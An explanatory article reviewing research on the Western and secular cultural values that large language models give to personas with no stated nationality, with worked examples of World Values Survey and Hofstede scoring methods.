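# Western and English-speaking cultural defaults in AI personas with no stated nationality

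## What does it mean for a persona to have no stated nationality?

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can write in the voice of a person the user describes, called a persona. Many of these descriptions don't say where the person comes from. For example, in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) gave five models a prompt that starts "You are an average human being working as an accountant." Nothing in that sentence points to a country, so the model has to supply the persona's values, norms and background, which are called its cultural default. Across a range of jobs, the personas in the study mostly gave answers that reflected Western-leaning values.

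For many tasks, such as adding up a column of figures, the missing nationality makes no difference. It matters when the model, answering as this accountant, must rate how important God is in the accountant's life on a scale from 1 to 10, because low and high ratings are each ordinary in some countries and rare in others. The study's instructions allow only a number, without reasons, so the model cannot reply that the answer depends on where the accountant grew up. Another question lists eleven qualities that children might learn at home, including independence, obedience and religious faith, and allows up to five choices. Any five will be closer to the typical answer in some societies than in others.

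Eren and colleagues use the phrase "average human being" because earlier researchers had used it to bring out hidden biases. They do not believe that such a person exists, and they do not take the phrase to specify the average answer of everyone alive. Adding "accountant" makes that literal reading harder still, because accountants live in every country and the prompt gives no rule for averaging them. The middle of the scale is not neutral either, because some populations come closer than others to a 5 for God.

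### Four conditions that studies often merge

In the simplest test, a researcher gives the model a survey question with no persona. Giving the model a persona but no country, like the accountant, is a different test. A country prompt also states the nationality, as in "You are an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand". Sometimes the user mentions their own country instead. A woman who tells a chatbot that she lives in Lagos and asks how to turn down a wedding invitation wants advice that works in Lagos, but she has not asked the chatbot to be Nigerian.

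Results from one condition may not carry over to another. If a bare model rates the importance of God at 1, the rating may describe the model itself, a machine without a religion, and would then be poor evidence about the accountant. A country prompt tests what the model can produce about Thailand when asked, so it doesn't show what the model produces when the prompt names no country.

Most of the published evidence concerns the bare model or a persona with a stated country, though the papers' labels make this hard to see. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) reports the "default" answers of five OpenAI models, but its default prompt opens with "You are an average human being", which is a very thin persona. The study tried ten versions of this prompt, including "a typical person" and "a world citizen". *The American Ghost in the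 Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) has a condition called "None" in which the model is "an average person". Eren and colleagues' generic example is a survey question with no persona. "Default", "generic" and "no cultural prompting" can each mean either a bare model or a persona with no stated nationality, and readers can tell which only from the prompt. It is also uncertain how well results from a persona as thin as "an average person" transfer to one with a job, a family and a name.

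### Biography, norms and values

A default can show up in the facts of a persona's life. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) had gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, invent a person for each of 93,312 combinations of attitudes, such as very religious, trusting and not proud of the nation. The prompt fixed the attitudes, and the model chose the name, age, job and a plausible country. North America and Europe dominated its choices of country, and the United States was the most common.

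A persona's norms, meaning its sense of what is proper, can also reveal a cultural default. Suppose the accountant finds a mistake in a superior's figures. Countries differ on whether the accountant should say so in the meeting, and how bluntly. According to *Evaluating the cultural alignment of multilingual LLMs in typical Japanese workplace scenarios*, people in a Japanese workplace are expected to respect hierarchy, speak indirectly and restrain their emotions, and a model can write fluent Japanese that breaks these unwritten rules.

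The third level is values, which researchers usually measure through survey answers. The three levels can reflect different cultures in the same persona. A model could name an accountant Kenji and house him in Osaka, but have him contradict his boss in front of clients and hold opinions on religion typical of Sweden. Most measurements in this field are of values, largely because international surveys supply human answers for comparison. Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in ordinary conversation, so a default in values is at best indirect evidence of a default in norms.

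### The World Values Survey and the Inglehart-Welzel map

The World Values Survey (WVS) has collected answers about religion, politics, family and work since the early 1980s, in about a hundred countries. Researchers often merge it with the European Values Study, which includes the same key questions. Tao and colleagues used the merged data for 2005 to 2022, with 393,536 responses from 112 countries and territories. They dropped five for lack of valid answers, leaving 107.

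Ronald Inglehart, who founded the association behind the survey, and his colleague Christian Welzel condensed these data into a chart with two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains it as the importance of religious doctrine in a society. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. The association interprets this axis as the freedom of individuals to plan their lives apart from obligations to kin.

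*World Value Survey Data*, a set of notes on the survey's variables, lists ten questions that are enough to place a country on the two axes, five for each. The last column below shows how strongly each question correlates with its axis across 65 societies surveyed in the 1990s.

| Question | Answer at the traditional or survival end | Axis | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of God in one's life (1 to 10) | Very important | Traditional–secular | 0.91 |
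| Qualities children should learn (autonomy index) | Obedience and religious faith | Traditional–secular | 0.88 |
| Is abortion justifiable? (1 to 10) | Never | Traditional–secular | 0.78 |
| Pride in one's nationality (1 to 4) | Very proud | Traditional–secular | 0.78 |
| Would more respect for authority be good? | Good | Traditional–secular | 0.72 |
| Most important aims for the country (postmaterialism index) | Order and stable prices | Survival–self-expression | 0.86 |
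| Happiness (1 to 4) | Not very happy | Survival–self-expression | 0.81 |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? (1 to 10) | Never | Survival–self-expression | 0.78 |
| Signing a petition | Never would | Survival–self-expression | 0.77 |
| Can one trust most people? | One has to be careful | Survival–self-expression | 0.56 |

Two of the ten are indices calculated from several choices. For the autonomy index, each quality counts 1 if the respondent picks it and 2 if not, and the index is (faith + obedience) − (independence + determination). An accountant who picks faith and obedience but neither of the others scores (1 + 1) − (2 + 2) = −2, and one who makes the opposite choices scores +2. The postmaterialism index is 1 for a respondent whose top two aims are order and fighting price rises, 3 for one whose top two are a greater say in government and free speech, and 2 for one who picks an aim from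 each pair.

Turning ten answers into a point takes a few steps. The researcher subtracts from each answer the mean in the human data and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If the mean for God were 7 and the standard deviation 3 (invented figures), an answer of 1 would become −2. Principal component analysis, a method that finds the combinations of questions on which respondents differ most, supplies a set of weights for each axis. A further adjustment, varimax rotation, turns the axes so that each question counts mainly towards one of them. The weighted sums are PC1 and PC2, and a fixed rescaling gives the coordinates:

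horizontal = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

vertical = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A country's point is the average over its respondents. For a model, Tao and colleagues averaged over their ten wordings of the prompt, with the temperature (the amount of chance in the model's choice of words) set to zero. The weights that define the axes come only from the human data, so a model's answers do not affect them. The straight-line distance between two points measures cultural distance. GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, lay 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so neighbours on the map can still disagree on many questions. Greco and colleagues, who also gave their model no nationality, found it in the upper right of the map, which represents secular and self-expression values.

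Two of the ten questions assume that the respondent has a country. A human interviewer names the nationality, as in "How proud are you to be French?" Tao and colleagues had to write "your nationality" instead, so their "average human being" persona rates its pride in a nationality it was never given. The question about national aims refers to "this country", which is also unspecified.

### The Values Survey Module

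The other common instrument comes from Geert Hofstede, who based his account of national cultures on a survey of IBM employees between 1967 and 1972. The current version of his questionnaire, the Values Survey Module 2013 (VSM 2013), has 24 questions about values, each with five possible answers, and six about the respondent, two of which ask for current nationality and nationality at birth. Each of the six indices is calculated from four of the value questions. In the formulas, m04 is a group's mean answer to question 4. The descriptions follow Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, who tested three of the six scales in 57 countries and found them unreliable.

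| Index | What a high score stands for | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | People accept and expect unequal power | 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C |
| Individualism | People look after themselves and their immediate family | 35(m04 − m01) + 35(m09 − m06) + C |
| Masculinity | Preference for achievement, assertiveness and material reward | 35(m05 − m03) + 35(m08 − m10) + C |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Discomfort with ambiguous situations | 40(m18 − m15) + 25(m21 − m24) + C |
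| Long-term orientation | Thrift and education as preparation for the future | 40(m13 − m14) + 25(m19 − m22) + C |
| Indulgence | Freedom to enjoy life and have fun | 35(m12 − m11) + 40(m17 − m16) + C |

Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) measures individualism by having respondents imagine an ideal job and rate the importance of job security (question 4), time for personal or home life (1), work that family and friends respect (9) and interesting work (6). Lower ratings mean greater importance, from 1 for "of utmost importance" to 5 for hardly any. If a group's means are 2.4 for security, 1.6 for personal time, 2.5 for respect and 2.1 for interest, its index is 35 × (2.4 − 1.6) + 35 × (2.5 − 2.1) + C = 42 + C, where C is a constant. The group's preference for personal time over security raises the score, as does its preference for interesting work over work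 that family and friends respect.

The researcher chooses the constant C. *CulFiT* (2025) explains that it can bring scores into a range from 0 to 100 or tie new data to Hofstede's old results. Luther and Brown set it to 6.95 for individualism, which would raise this group's score from 42 to 48.95, while *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) sets it to 0, which would leave the score unchanged. Subtracting one group's score from another's cancels C, a fact that *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) relies on, but C does not cancel when a model's score is compared with Hofstede's published figures, such as 91 for the United States and 25 for Saudi Arabia.

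A formula that uses mean scores needs a group of respondents, and a model is not obviously a group. Luther and Brown created one by running each question 50 times per persona, the sample size Hofstede recommends, at the highest temperature setting so that the answers would vary. Hofstede's own company, Geert Hofstede BV, is stricter. On its *Values Survey Module* page, it restricts the questionnaire to comparing samples that come from two or more societies and match in everything but culture, and rules out using it on individuals, occupations or a single group. By that standard, the accountant's score means nothing on its own, and even comparing it with a nurse's would be a misuse.

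### Western, English-speaking and American

"Western", "English-speaking" and "American" are progressively narrower terms, though writers on this subject often use them interchangeably. The Inglehart-Welzel map sorts countries into eight cultural regions, with Protestant Europe, Catholic Europe and the English-speaking countries as three separate regions. A Western default need only be closer to these three than to the rest of the world. An English-speaking default has to be closer to, say, Australia than to the Netherlands, and an American default has to be closer to the United States than to Canada or New Zealand.

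The evidence about values supports the broad claim better than the narrow ones. In the study by Tao and colleagues, the countries nearest to GPT-4o were Finland, Andorra and the Netherlands, and those nearest to GPT-3.5-turbo were Sweden, Norway and Denmark. GPT-4, however, was near New Zealand and Australia. The United States was not among the three nearest countries listed for any of these models.

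Luther and Brown seem to find the opposite, since five of their eight models, including GPT-5, came closest to the United States. But they compared the models only with the United States, China, France, India, Iran and Japan. A model that answered exactly like an Australian could well have come closest to the United States because Australia was not included. Their result counts against a Chinese or Japanese default in those five models, but it does not show whether the default is American or more broadly English-speaking. It is also only weak evidence that the default is American rather than Western in general, because France was the only other Western country.

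The claims may also hold for different parts of a persona, such as its biography and its opinions. The model in Greco and colleagues' study most often invented American personas, while the models' survey answers in Tao and colleagues' study mostly resembled those of northern Europeans. The two studies used different models, so the contrast is only suggestive, but a persona could plausibly have an Ohio address and typically Dutch opinions.

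Many papers use a fourth word, WEIRD, which stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Behavioural scientists coined it in 2010 for the societies that supply most participants in psychology experiments, and over 90% of participants still come from the United States, Canada and a few countries in Western Europe. The scientists wanted to warn against generalising from these participants to all humans. They also cautioned against treating everyone else as a single "non-WEIRD" type, since societies outside the label may have little in common. The word describes a model's default only loosely, because Japan meets four of its five conditions and a model can resemble WEIRD societies in general without resembling the United States in particular.

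## Whose survey answers do models resemble when no country is named?

Since 2023, several teams have compared models' answers with those of people in dozens of countries. Most found the closest matches in rich Western democracies, though they disagree about which ones, partly because each team chose its own questions, countries and definition of closeness. Some gave the model the survey without assigning it a persona, some told it to be "an average person", and some asked it to predict how people in general would answer.

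### Results from 2023 and 2024

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) compares a model's answers to survey questions with the answers of people in different countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey (WVS). The researchers gave the questions to one of Anthropic's models, without a persona, and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. For each country, they calculated the share of people who chose each option. The similarity between the model and a country on one question is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between these two distributions. That distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. The model's overall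 similarity to a country is the average over all questions.

The model's answers were most similar to those from the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. However, the similarity measure ignores the order of the options, so if everyone in a country picks "agree strongly", a model that picks "agree" scores no better than one that picks "disagree strongly". *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) extended the comparison to nine open models. After training on human preferences, all nine matched American opinion more closely than Nigerian opinion.

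Also in 2023, Atari, Xue and colleagues, in *Which Humans?*, compared OpenAI's GPT with 94,278 people in 65 nations on 262 variables from the latest wave of the WVS. They sampled 1,000 GPT answers to each question, then correlated GPT's average answers with each nation's across all the variables. Among the 49 nations with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, GPT's similarity to a nation fell as this distance grew, with a correlation of −0.70. The distance therefore accounts for about half (0.70² = 0.49) of the variation in similarity between these nations.

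This correlation may reflect a resemblance to rich, developed societies in general rather than an American default. The team measured distance from the United States because it is a highly WEIRD society, and did not test whether distance from Canada or the Netherlands would predict GPT's similarity equally well. GPT's similarity to a nation correlated even more strongly, at 0.85, with both the United Nations' Human Development Index and income per head. When the team grouped nations by their answers, GPT fell closest to the United States and Uruguay, and then to a cluster that includes Canada, New Zealand, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest.

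Atari and colleagues also gave GPT two psychological tests. In the first, the respondent sees three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and says which two belong together. People in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard, because they belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because shampoo is used on hair. Across 20 such triads, GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland, out of 31 populations. In the second test, which is closer to using a persona with no stated nationality, the team asked GPT for ten ways "an average person" might complete a sentence that begins "I am". GPT tended to give personal characteristics, as WEIRD respondents do, while people in many other societies more often mention family ties and social roles.

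Tao and colleagues gave their models the persona of an "average human being" and plotted the answers on the Inglehart-Welzel map. All five OpenAI models fell on the self-expression side, near English-speaking and Protestant European countries and far from African and Islamic ones. GPT-4-turbo was 0.21 from the Netherlands and 0.28 from Switzerland, and GPT-3.5-turbo was 0.24 from Sweden. GPT-4 was farther away, at 0.86 from Australia, the nearest country the paper lists for it. That is about four times the distance between GPT-4o and Finland. The models' positions varied more on the vertical axis, which runs from traditional to secular values, and the team saw no trend there from older models to newer ones.

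The models were close to a few countries but far from most of the others. Their average distance from all 107 countries and territories ranged from 2.39 for GPT-3 to 3.35 for GPT-3.5-turbo, and Jordan was the farthest country from each of the four later models.

### A comparison with six countries

Luther and Brown had eight models answer Hofstede's VSM 2013 questionnaire as "an average person". They reworded some questions so that the models would answer them, for example by asking whether "the average person" is happy instead of whether the respondent is. The scores therefore mix the persona's preferences with the model's generalizations about people.

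The 50 runs are also an imperfect substitute for 50 respondents. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) point out in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* that variation among a model's repeated answers does not necessarily represent variation among people. This matters less for an average than for a measure of spread.

Each model's answers give it scores on six indices. Luther and Brown measure its distance from a country by adding up the absolute differences between the model's scores and the country's. The table shows this calculation for two models against Hofstede's American scores, as *Calibrated to Whom?* reports them.

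| Index | United States | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Difference | Claude Opus 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 40 | 40.10 | 0.10 | 26.10 | 13.90 |
| Individualism | 91 | 103.55 | 12.55 | 25.85 | 65.15 |
| Masculinity | 62 | 43.35 | 18.65 | 68.55 | 6.55 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 46 | 43.65 | 2.35 | 27.65 | 18.35 |
| Long-term orientation | 26 | 39.00 | 13.00 | 31.50 | 5.50 |
| Indulgence | 68 | 73.25 | 5.25 | 63.65 | 4.35 |
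| Total | | | 51.90 | | 113.80 |

The published totals are 52.13 and 114.19, and the small gaps come from rounding in the American scores. Luther and Brown treat an average difference of less than 15 points per index (a total under 90) as strong alignment and less than 20 (a total under 120) as softer alignment. Their distances for all eight models, with no country in the prompt, were as follows.

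| Model | United States | France | India | Iran | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.1 | 153.1 | 167.8 | 154.4 | 251.9 | 257.7 |
| GPT-5 | 87.1 | 205.3 | 187.4 | 201.6 | 255.1 | 237.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.9 | 172.6 | 224.0 | 134.2 | 272.1 | 313.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 107.8 | 154.5 | 153.2 | 131.4 | 244.6 | 223.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 114.2 | 218.8 | 154.9 | 145.1 | 217.2 | 160.5 |
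| Llama 3.1 | 181.3 | 81.6 | 78.8 | 67.6 | 144.3 | 145.4 |
| GPT-4 | 195.2 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 88.5 | 111.2 | 120.7 |
| Mistral Large | 192.1 | 224.3 | 214.9 | 205.9 | 179.3 | 217.6 |

Five models came closest to the United States, and two, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, came closest to Iran. Mistral Large was not close to any of the six countries. Even the nearest, Japan, was an average of 30 points away per index.

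The list was also short and included no other English-speaking country. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), a companion study that compared six models with only the United States and China, names Britain, Australia and Singapore among the countries that might be closer.

A total can also hide a large mismatch on a single index. Claude Opus 4 counts as closest to the United States, yet its individualism score of 25.85 is almost the same as Hofstede's 25 for Saudi Arabia, and that index accounts for more than half of its distance from the United States. Two models can also be near the same country without resembling each other. By the same sum, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5 are 102.6 points apart, farther than either is from the United States.

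Among the five models closest to the United States, France was the second-closest country only for DeepSeek-V3.1, where it was about one point closer than Iran. Iran or India came second for the other four, and for Claude Opus 4 France was the farthest of all six countries. A general Western default should have put France second, so these results give little support for calling the default "Western". Part of the reason may be that Hofstede's indices separate France from the United States more sharply than the Inglehart-Welzel map does.

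Which country GPT-4's answers most resemble can depend heavily on the questionnaire. Both teams gave it much the same persona, but its answers were closest to Australia's on Tao and colleagues' map and closest to Iran's in Luther and Brown's study, where the United States was the farthest of the six countries. Choosing different constants for Hofstede's indices could also change the ranking of countries.

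### Newer models and larger sets of countries

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, with people in 66 countries and regions. They chose 144 opinion questions from the World Values Survey (WVS) and dropped those that require a nationality, such as questions about "this country". They asked each model what percentage of people would choose each option, "based on your understanding of how humans may respond". The task was to predict people's answers, which a model could do well without sharing any of their opinions.

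Their measure does take the order of the options into account. It counts how much of one distribution has to move, and how far along the scale, to match the other. Suppose a question has four options, a model puts 100% on the first, and in some country half the people choose the first and half the third. Half of the model's share has to move two steps, a total distance of 0.5 × 2 = 1. The largest possible distance is 3, so the score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

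On this measure, the models were a good match for the United States and Canada, but also for Chile, Thailand, Mongolia and Slovakia. They were the worst match for Bangladesh, Myanmar, Libya and Egypt. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States, 0.895 for Chile and 0.786 for Egypt.

Thailand and Mongolia probably appear in a list of Western defaults because some countries are more typical than others. Liu and colleagues also scored the average of all human answers against each country, and found that models tend to match the countries that this average matches. The Netherlands and New Zealand differ from most other countries, so a forecast for humanity as a whole would probably match them poorly. Given how well the human average matches each country, DeepSeek-R1 matched Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia worse than expected, the United States about as well as expected, and Canada better than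 expected. A tilt towards a few developed countries therefore remains even in forecasts, but it is smaller than the raw ranking suggests.

Two teams published results for newer models in August 2026. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated Tao and colleagues' procedure with twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small open models from the United States, France and China. They used a map built from 88 countries and similar personas with no stated nationality. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten fell in its self-expression half, and their average position was close to the one Tao and colleagues reported for OpenAI's models.

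"The self-expression half" of the map is broad, however. Tao and colleagues put Uruguay about 1.57 from GPT-4o, whose horizontal coordinate was 3.35, so Uruguay must lie in that half too. The ten models were also widely scattered within it. GPT-4o was at (3.66, 0.18) and GPT-4o-mini at (6.05, −1.72), about 3 units apart. That exceeds GPT-4o's average distance from a country in the earlier study, though the two maps use slightly different sets of countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much nearer the middle, at (1.28, 0.39), and two small Qwen models were so secular that they fell above the top edge of the chart. Nguyen and Ahmad found that changing the prompt's tone could move a model by as much as 2.4 units, so a model's nearest country on this map may depend as much on the prompt as on the model.

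In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) used the European Social Survey, which earlier studies had not used. They compared ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They gave the models no persona and no country, asked each question 20 times and kept each model's most frequent answer. To score how closely a model matched a respondent on a question, they divided the gap between the two answers by the number of options and subtracted the result from 1. If a respondent chooses 2 on a five-option question and the model chooses 4, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

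The models matched Swedes best and Bulgarians worst, with average scores 0.09 apart. They generally matched Scandinavian and central European countries well and some Balkan and Baltic countries badly. The gaps between countries barely changed when the team reweighted each country's respondents to have the same mix of social characteristics as the whole sample. This suggests that Swedes didn't come first merely because more of them belong to groups that models match everywhere, such as people with degrees.

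The models also matched richer and more educated people better than poorer and less educated ones, and non-religious people better than religious ones. Among religious groups, they matched Protestants better than Catholics, and they matched Muslims least well of any social group in the study. On questions about gender equality and the acceptance of gay people, most of the models either refused to answer or supported equal rights, which may explain part of the gap between religious and non-religious respondents.

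All of these studies use survey questions, which few people ask a chatbot. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that models' written responses in English, French, Italian and Portuguese also mostly expressed secular-rational and self-expression values, though some models departed from this in Hindi. This suggests that the tilt extends beyond numerical ratings.

### Western, Protestant European or American?

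Of the three labels, "Western" has the broadest support. In studies that compared many countries, the models' answers were usually closest to those from countries in Western Europe, North America and Australasia, while Jordan, Libya, Egypt, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Bangladesh were among the worst matches. But the label is imprecise. Uruguay and Chile ranked near the top often enough to suggest that the models' answers reflect something these countries share with the West, perhaps secular or liberal attitudes. Within Europe, the models matched Sweden far better than Bulgaria.

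The label "Protestant European" fits the evidence on values about religion, sexuality and authority. Tao and colleagues found this pattern for most of the OpenAI models, and Wightman and colleagues found something similar using newer models, a different survey (the European Social Survey) and no persona. Their agreement is stronger evidence than another run of the same ten questions would be. But the European Social Survey includes neither the United States nor Australia, so it cannot show whether the models are closer to Sweden than to those countries.

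The evidence that models' answers resemble Americans' in particular comes mainly from surveys with a wider range of topics. Durmus and colleagues, Atari and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues each found the United States at or near the top for similarity, but alongside other countries, such as Canada, Australia, Uruguay or Chile. Luther and Brown's result looks more distinctly American, mostly because their list contained so few other countries.

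The position of the United States on the Inglehart-Welzel map may partly explain why models' answers place them near northern Europe. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes survey data in which Australia and the Nordic countries cluster towards the self-expression end, while the United States is closer to the survival end. A model that gives very tolerant and trusting answers will therefore fall past the United States, among the Nordic countries, even if it agrees with Americans on many questions that the map leaves out. The evidence so far makes it reasonable to expect a model to give a person of unstated nationality broadly Western and fairly secular values, but it does not show that those values will be specifically American.

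### Near a country but unlike its people

A model can rank closest to a country in these comparisons and still answer very differently from people there. When Durmus and colleagues asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, their model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of people in Turkey and 83% of people in Russia chose the economy. The model was nearer to Americans than to Russians, but it was far more one-sided than either. On another question, about 31% of both Americans and Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, while the model gave that answer a probability of 0.8%.

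Atari and colleagues found a similar mismatch across their whole survey. They reduced its 262 variables to the independent dimensions on which nations differ most. GPT lay close to WEIRD countries on the two most important dimensions but was an outlier from all the human populations on the third and fourth, which a map with two axes would not show. For three of the eight models in Liu and colleagues' study, including DeepSeek-V3, the average of all human answers matched every country, including the United States, at least as well as the model did.

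A model can also score well by choosing middling answers, because the score depends only on the gap between the model's answer and a person's, and the middle of the scale is never very far from anyone's answer. Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest average score in Wightman and colleagues' study (0.745), and Mistral Large both tended to choose the middle. The team concluded that people's own tendency towards extreme or moderate answers could not explain the main differences between groups. The absolute scores are harder to interpret, because a population in which everyone chose the midpoint would be unusual. Country explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in how well a given model matched different people, so it is a rough guide to individuals.

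In *Calibrated to Whom?*, a model's default answers were closer to those it gave as American personas than to those it gave as Saudi personas, but they did not closely resemble either. The paper tested JEV, a model released in September 2026 that assigns probabilities to fixed answers instead of writing text. JEV answered the VSM 2013 as American personas, as Saudi personas and with no persona, and each set of answers was treated as a point with six coordinates. In English, the average American and Saudi points were 100.3 apart, and the default was 61.5 from the American point and 111 from the Saudi one. On the line between them, with the American end at 0 and the Saudi end at 1, the position closest to the default was 0.08. That position alone makes the default look almost entirely American, but the default was 61 points away from the line. JEV produced the answers for both groups of personas,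 so these distances don't measure how close it is to real Americans. They do show that its answers with no persona were a poor substitute even for the answers it gave as an American.

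## What culture do models give a persona whose nationality is left out?

Eren and colleagues tested what values models give a persona with a job but no stated nationality. They put the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map to five open-weight models: Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, Google's Gemma 3, and two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Each prompt gave the persona one of 234 occupations, such as actuary, dancer or pipefitter. Like Tao and colleagues, they averaged each occupation's position over several wordings of the prompt. They grouped related occupations into fields, calculated the centre of each of the map's eight cultural regions from its countries, and assigned each occupation and field to the region with the nearest centre.

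### Values across 234 occupations

On average across the five models, most fields landed on the self-expression side of the map, around Protestant Europe. Design, computer science research, counselling and social services were far out on that side. Accounting and audit, insurance, intelligence analysis and cybersecurity were more secular and nearer to the Confucian region, which includes China, Japan and South Korea. Construction, repair, logistics and law enforcement were closer to the middle of the map, near the boundaries between Catholic Europe, Orthodox Europe, and West and South Asia.

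The accountant is therefore one of the exceptions, but the models didn't necessarily treat this persona as Chinese. People in the Confucian region tend to give secular answers and to score lower on self-expression than northern Europeans do, so a cautious, non-religious persona will land near them wherever it comes from. The nearest-centre rule also assigns every point to a region, even points far from all eight centres.

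Religious jobs shifted the personas' answers towards traditional values. Pastors' answers moved towards those of Latin America, while rabbis' and chaplains' stayed near those of the English-speaking countries, which are more traditional than Protestant Europe. The other jobs near the English-speaking centre were varied and included emergency response, transport and real estate. Protestant Europe had the closest matches in every model and the widest variety of jobs near it, so for most occupations the default in this study was more northern European than English-speaking.

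No occupation came close on the map to the centre of the African-Islamic region or of West and South Asia. Much the same few occupations came nearest each time: military, police and prison officers, judges, prosecutors, pipefitters, contractors and religious leaders.

The models sometimes placed different jobs nearest to the same culture. In Gemma 3 and the two gpt-oss models, the jobs nearest to Orthodox Europe were mostly in prisons, policing and law, whereas in Llama 3.3 they were mostly building trades. For personas in general, *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) similarly reports that when a prompt leaves a value unspecified, the model tends to fall back on a default persona, which differs between models.

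No one yet knows whether the models portray people in these jobs accurately. Eren and colleagues had no human survey data by occupation, so they could not check whether real pipefitters are culturally closer to Orthodox Europe than real dancers are. They also used ChatGPT to draw up the list of occupations, and they warn that such a list may not match the jobs people actually do. For example, museum curators and wildlife biologists each count as much as police officers.

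### Could education explain the Western tilt?

Part of the tilt might be accurate, because many of the 234 occupations require a degree, and people with degrees lean towards Western values in much of the world. White and Muthukrishna (2026), in *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries*, compared more and less educated people in 95 countries, using the answers of 268,992 respondents to the World Values Survey. They measured the distance between groups with the cultural fixation index, which is based on how differently the groups' answers are distributed. More educated people were closer than less educated people to the English-speaking countries and Western Europe, but not significantly closer to China, Russia or India. Neither income nor self-reported status showed the same pattern.

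According to *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026), a summary by the London School of Economics, more educated people were significantly closer culturally to the United States in 70% of the countries studied. Russians with a university degree, for example, were much closer to Americans than Russians with little education, who were very distant. The researchers describe this as a shift towards broader Western norms, such as individualism and trust in strangers, rather than specifically American values.

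A model that perfectly reproduced the world's scientists or auditors would therefore place them somewhat nearer to Sweden than it would place the world's population. How much nearer is unknown, because without human data by occupation, the effect of education cannot be subtracted from the positions that Eren and colleagues found.

Education can hardly be the whole explanation. The "average human being" in Tao and colleagues' study was given no job or degree, and still came out near northern Europe. Education also poorly predicts where occupations fall on the map. Dancers, who rarely need a degree, were near Protestant Europe, while judges and prosecutors, who usually need one, moved towards the middle of the map along with police officers. The models' answers seem to have depended more on authority and religion than on schooling. The list of occupations includes an education level for each,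 which would allow a direct comparison, but the published results are grouped by occupation and field.

Education may also leave large differences between countries intact. *Can education change the world?* used 139,991 survey respondents from 96 countries and a scale built from the items behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. It concluded that education widens the gap in liberal values between developed and developing countries. This is compatible with White and Muthukrishna's result. Suppose a degree moves people in a rich country 1 point towards liberal values and people in a poor country 0.3 points (invented figures). Both groups have moved in a Western direction, but the gap has grown by 0.7 points. If so, educated accountants in Cairo and Stockholm would differ more than less educated people in those cities do, and a model that gives all accountants the same values would miss that larger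 difference.

A model may also give the persona a college education by default. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared models' judgements with those of human annotators, who label texts for researchers. When the prompt included no demographic profile, the models matched college-educated annotators better than less educated ones, and White annotators better than Black or Asian ones. They matched men and women about equally well. If the default persona is college-educated, controlling for education would remove part of the default.

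### Between an American and a Saudi persona

Comparing a persona with real people requires human data that researchers often lack. An alternative is to compare it with personas from the same model whose nationality the prompt does state. *Calibrated to Whom?* did this with JEV, whose default, as noted earlier, lay at 0.08 on a line from its own American personas (0) to its own Saudi ones (1). The formula for this position is:

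t = (b − u) · (s − u) / |s − u|²

Here b is the default persona's set of six Hofstede scores, u is the average for the American personas, and s is the average for the Saudi personas. For each index, the calculation multiplies the default's difference from the American average by the Saudi average's difference from the American average. The sum of the six products, divided by the squared length of the line from u to s, is t, which marks the point on that line closest to the default.

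The English distances given earlier lead to the same number. The default is 61.5 index points from the American average and 111.0 from the Saudi average, and the two averages are 100.3 points apart.

t = (61.5² + 100.3² − 111.0²) / (2 × 100.3²) = 1,521 / 20,120 ≈ 0.08

The closest point on the line is therefore about 7.6 index points from the American end. By Pythagoras, the default's distance from the line is √(61.5² − 7.6²), or 61.0. Nearly all of the difference between the default and the American personas is therefore unrelated to how Americans differ from Saudis.

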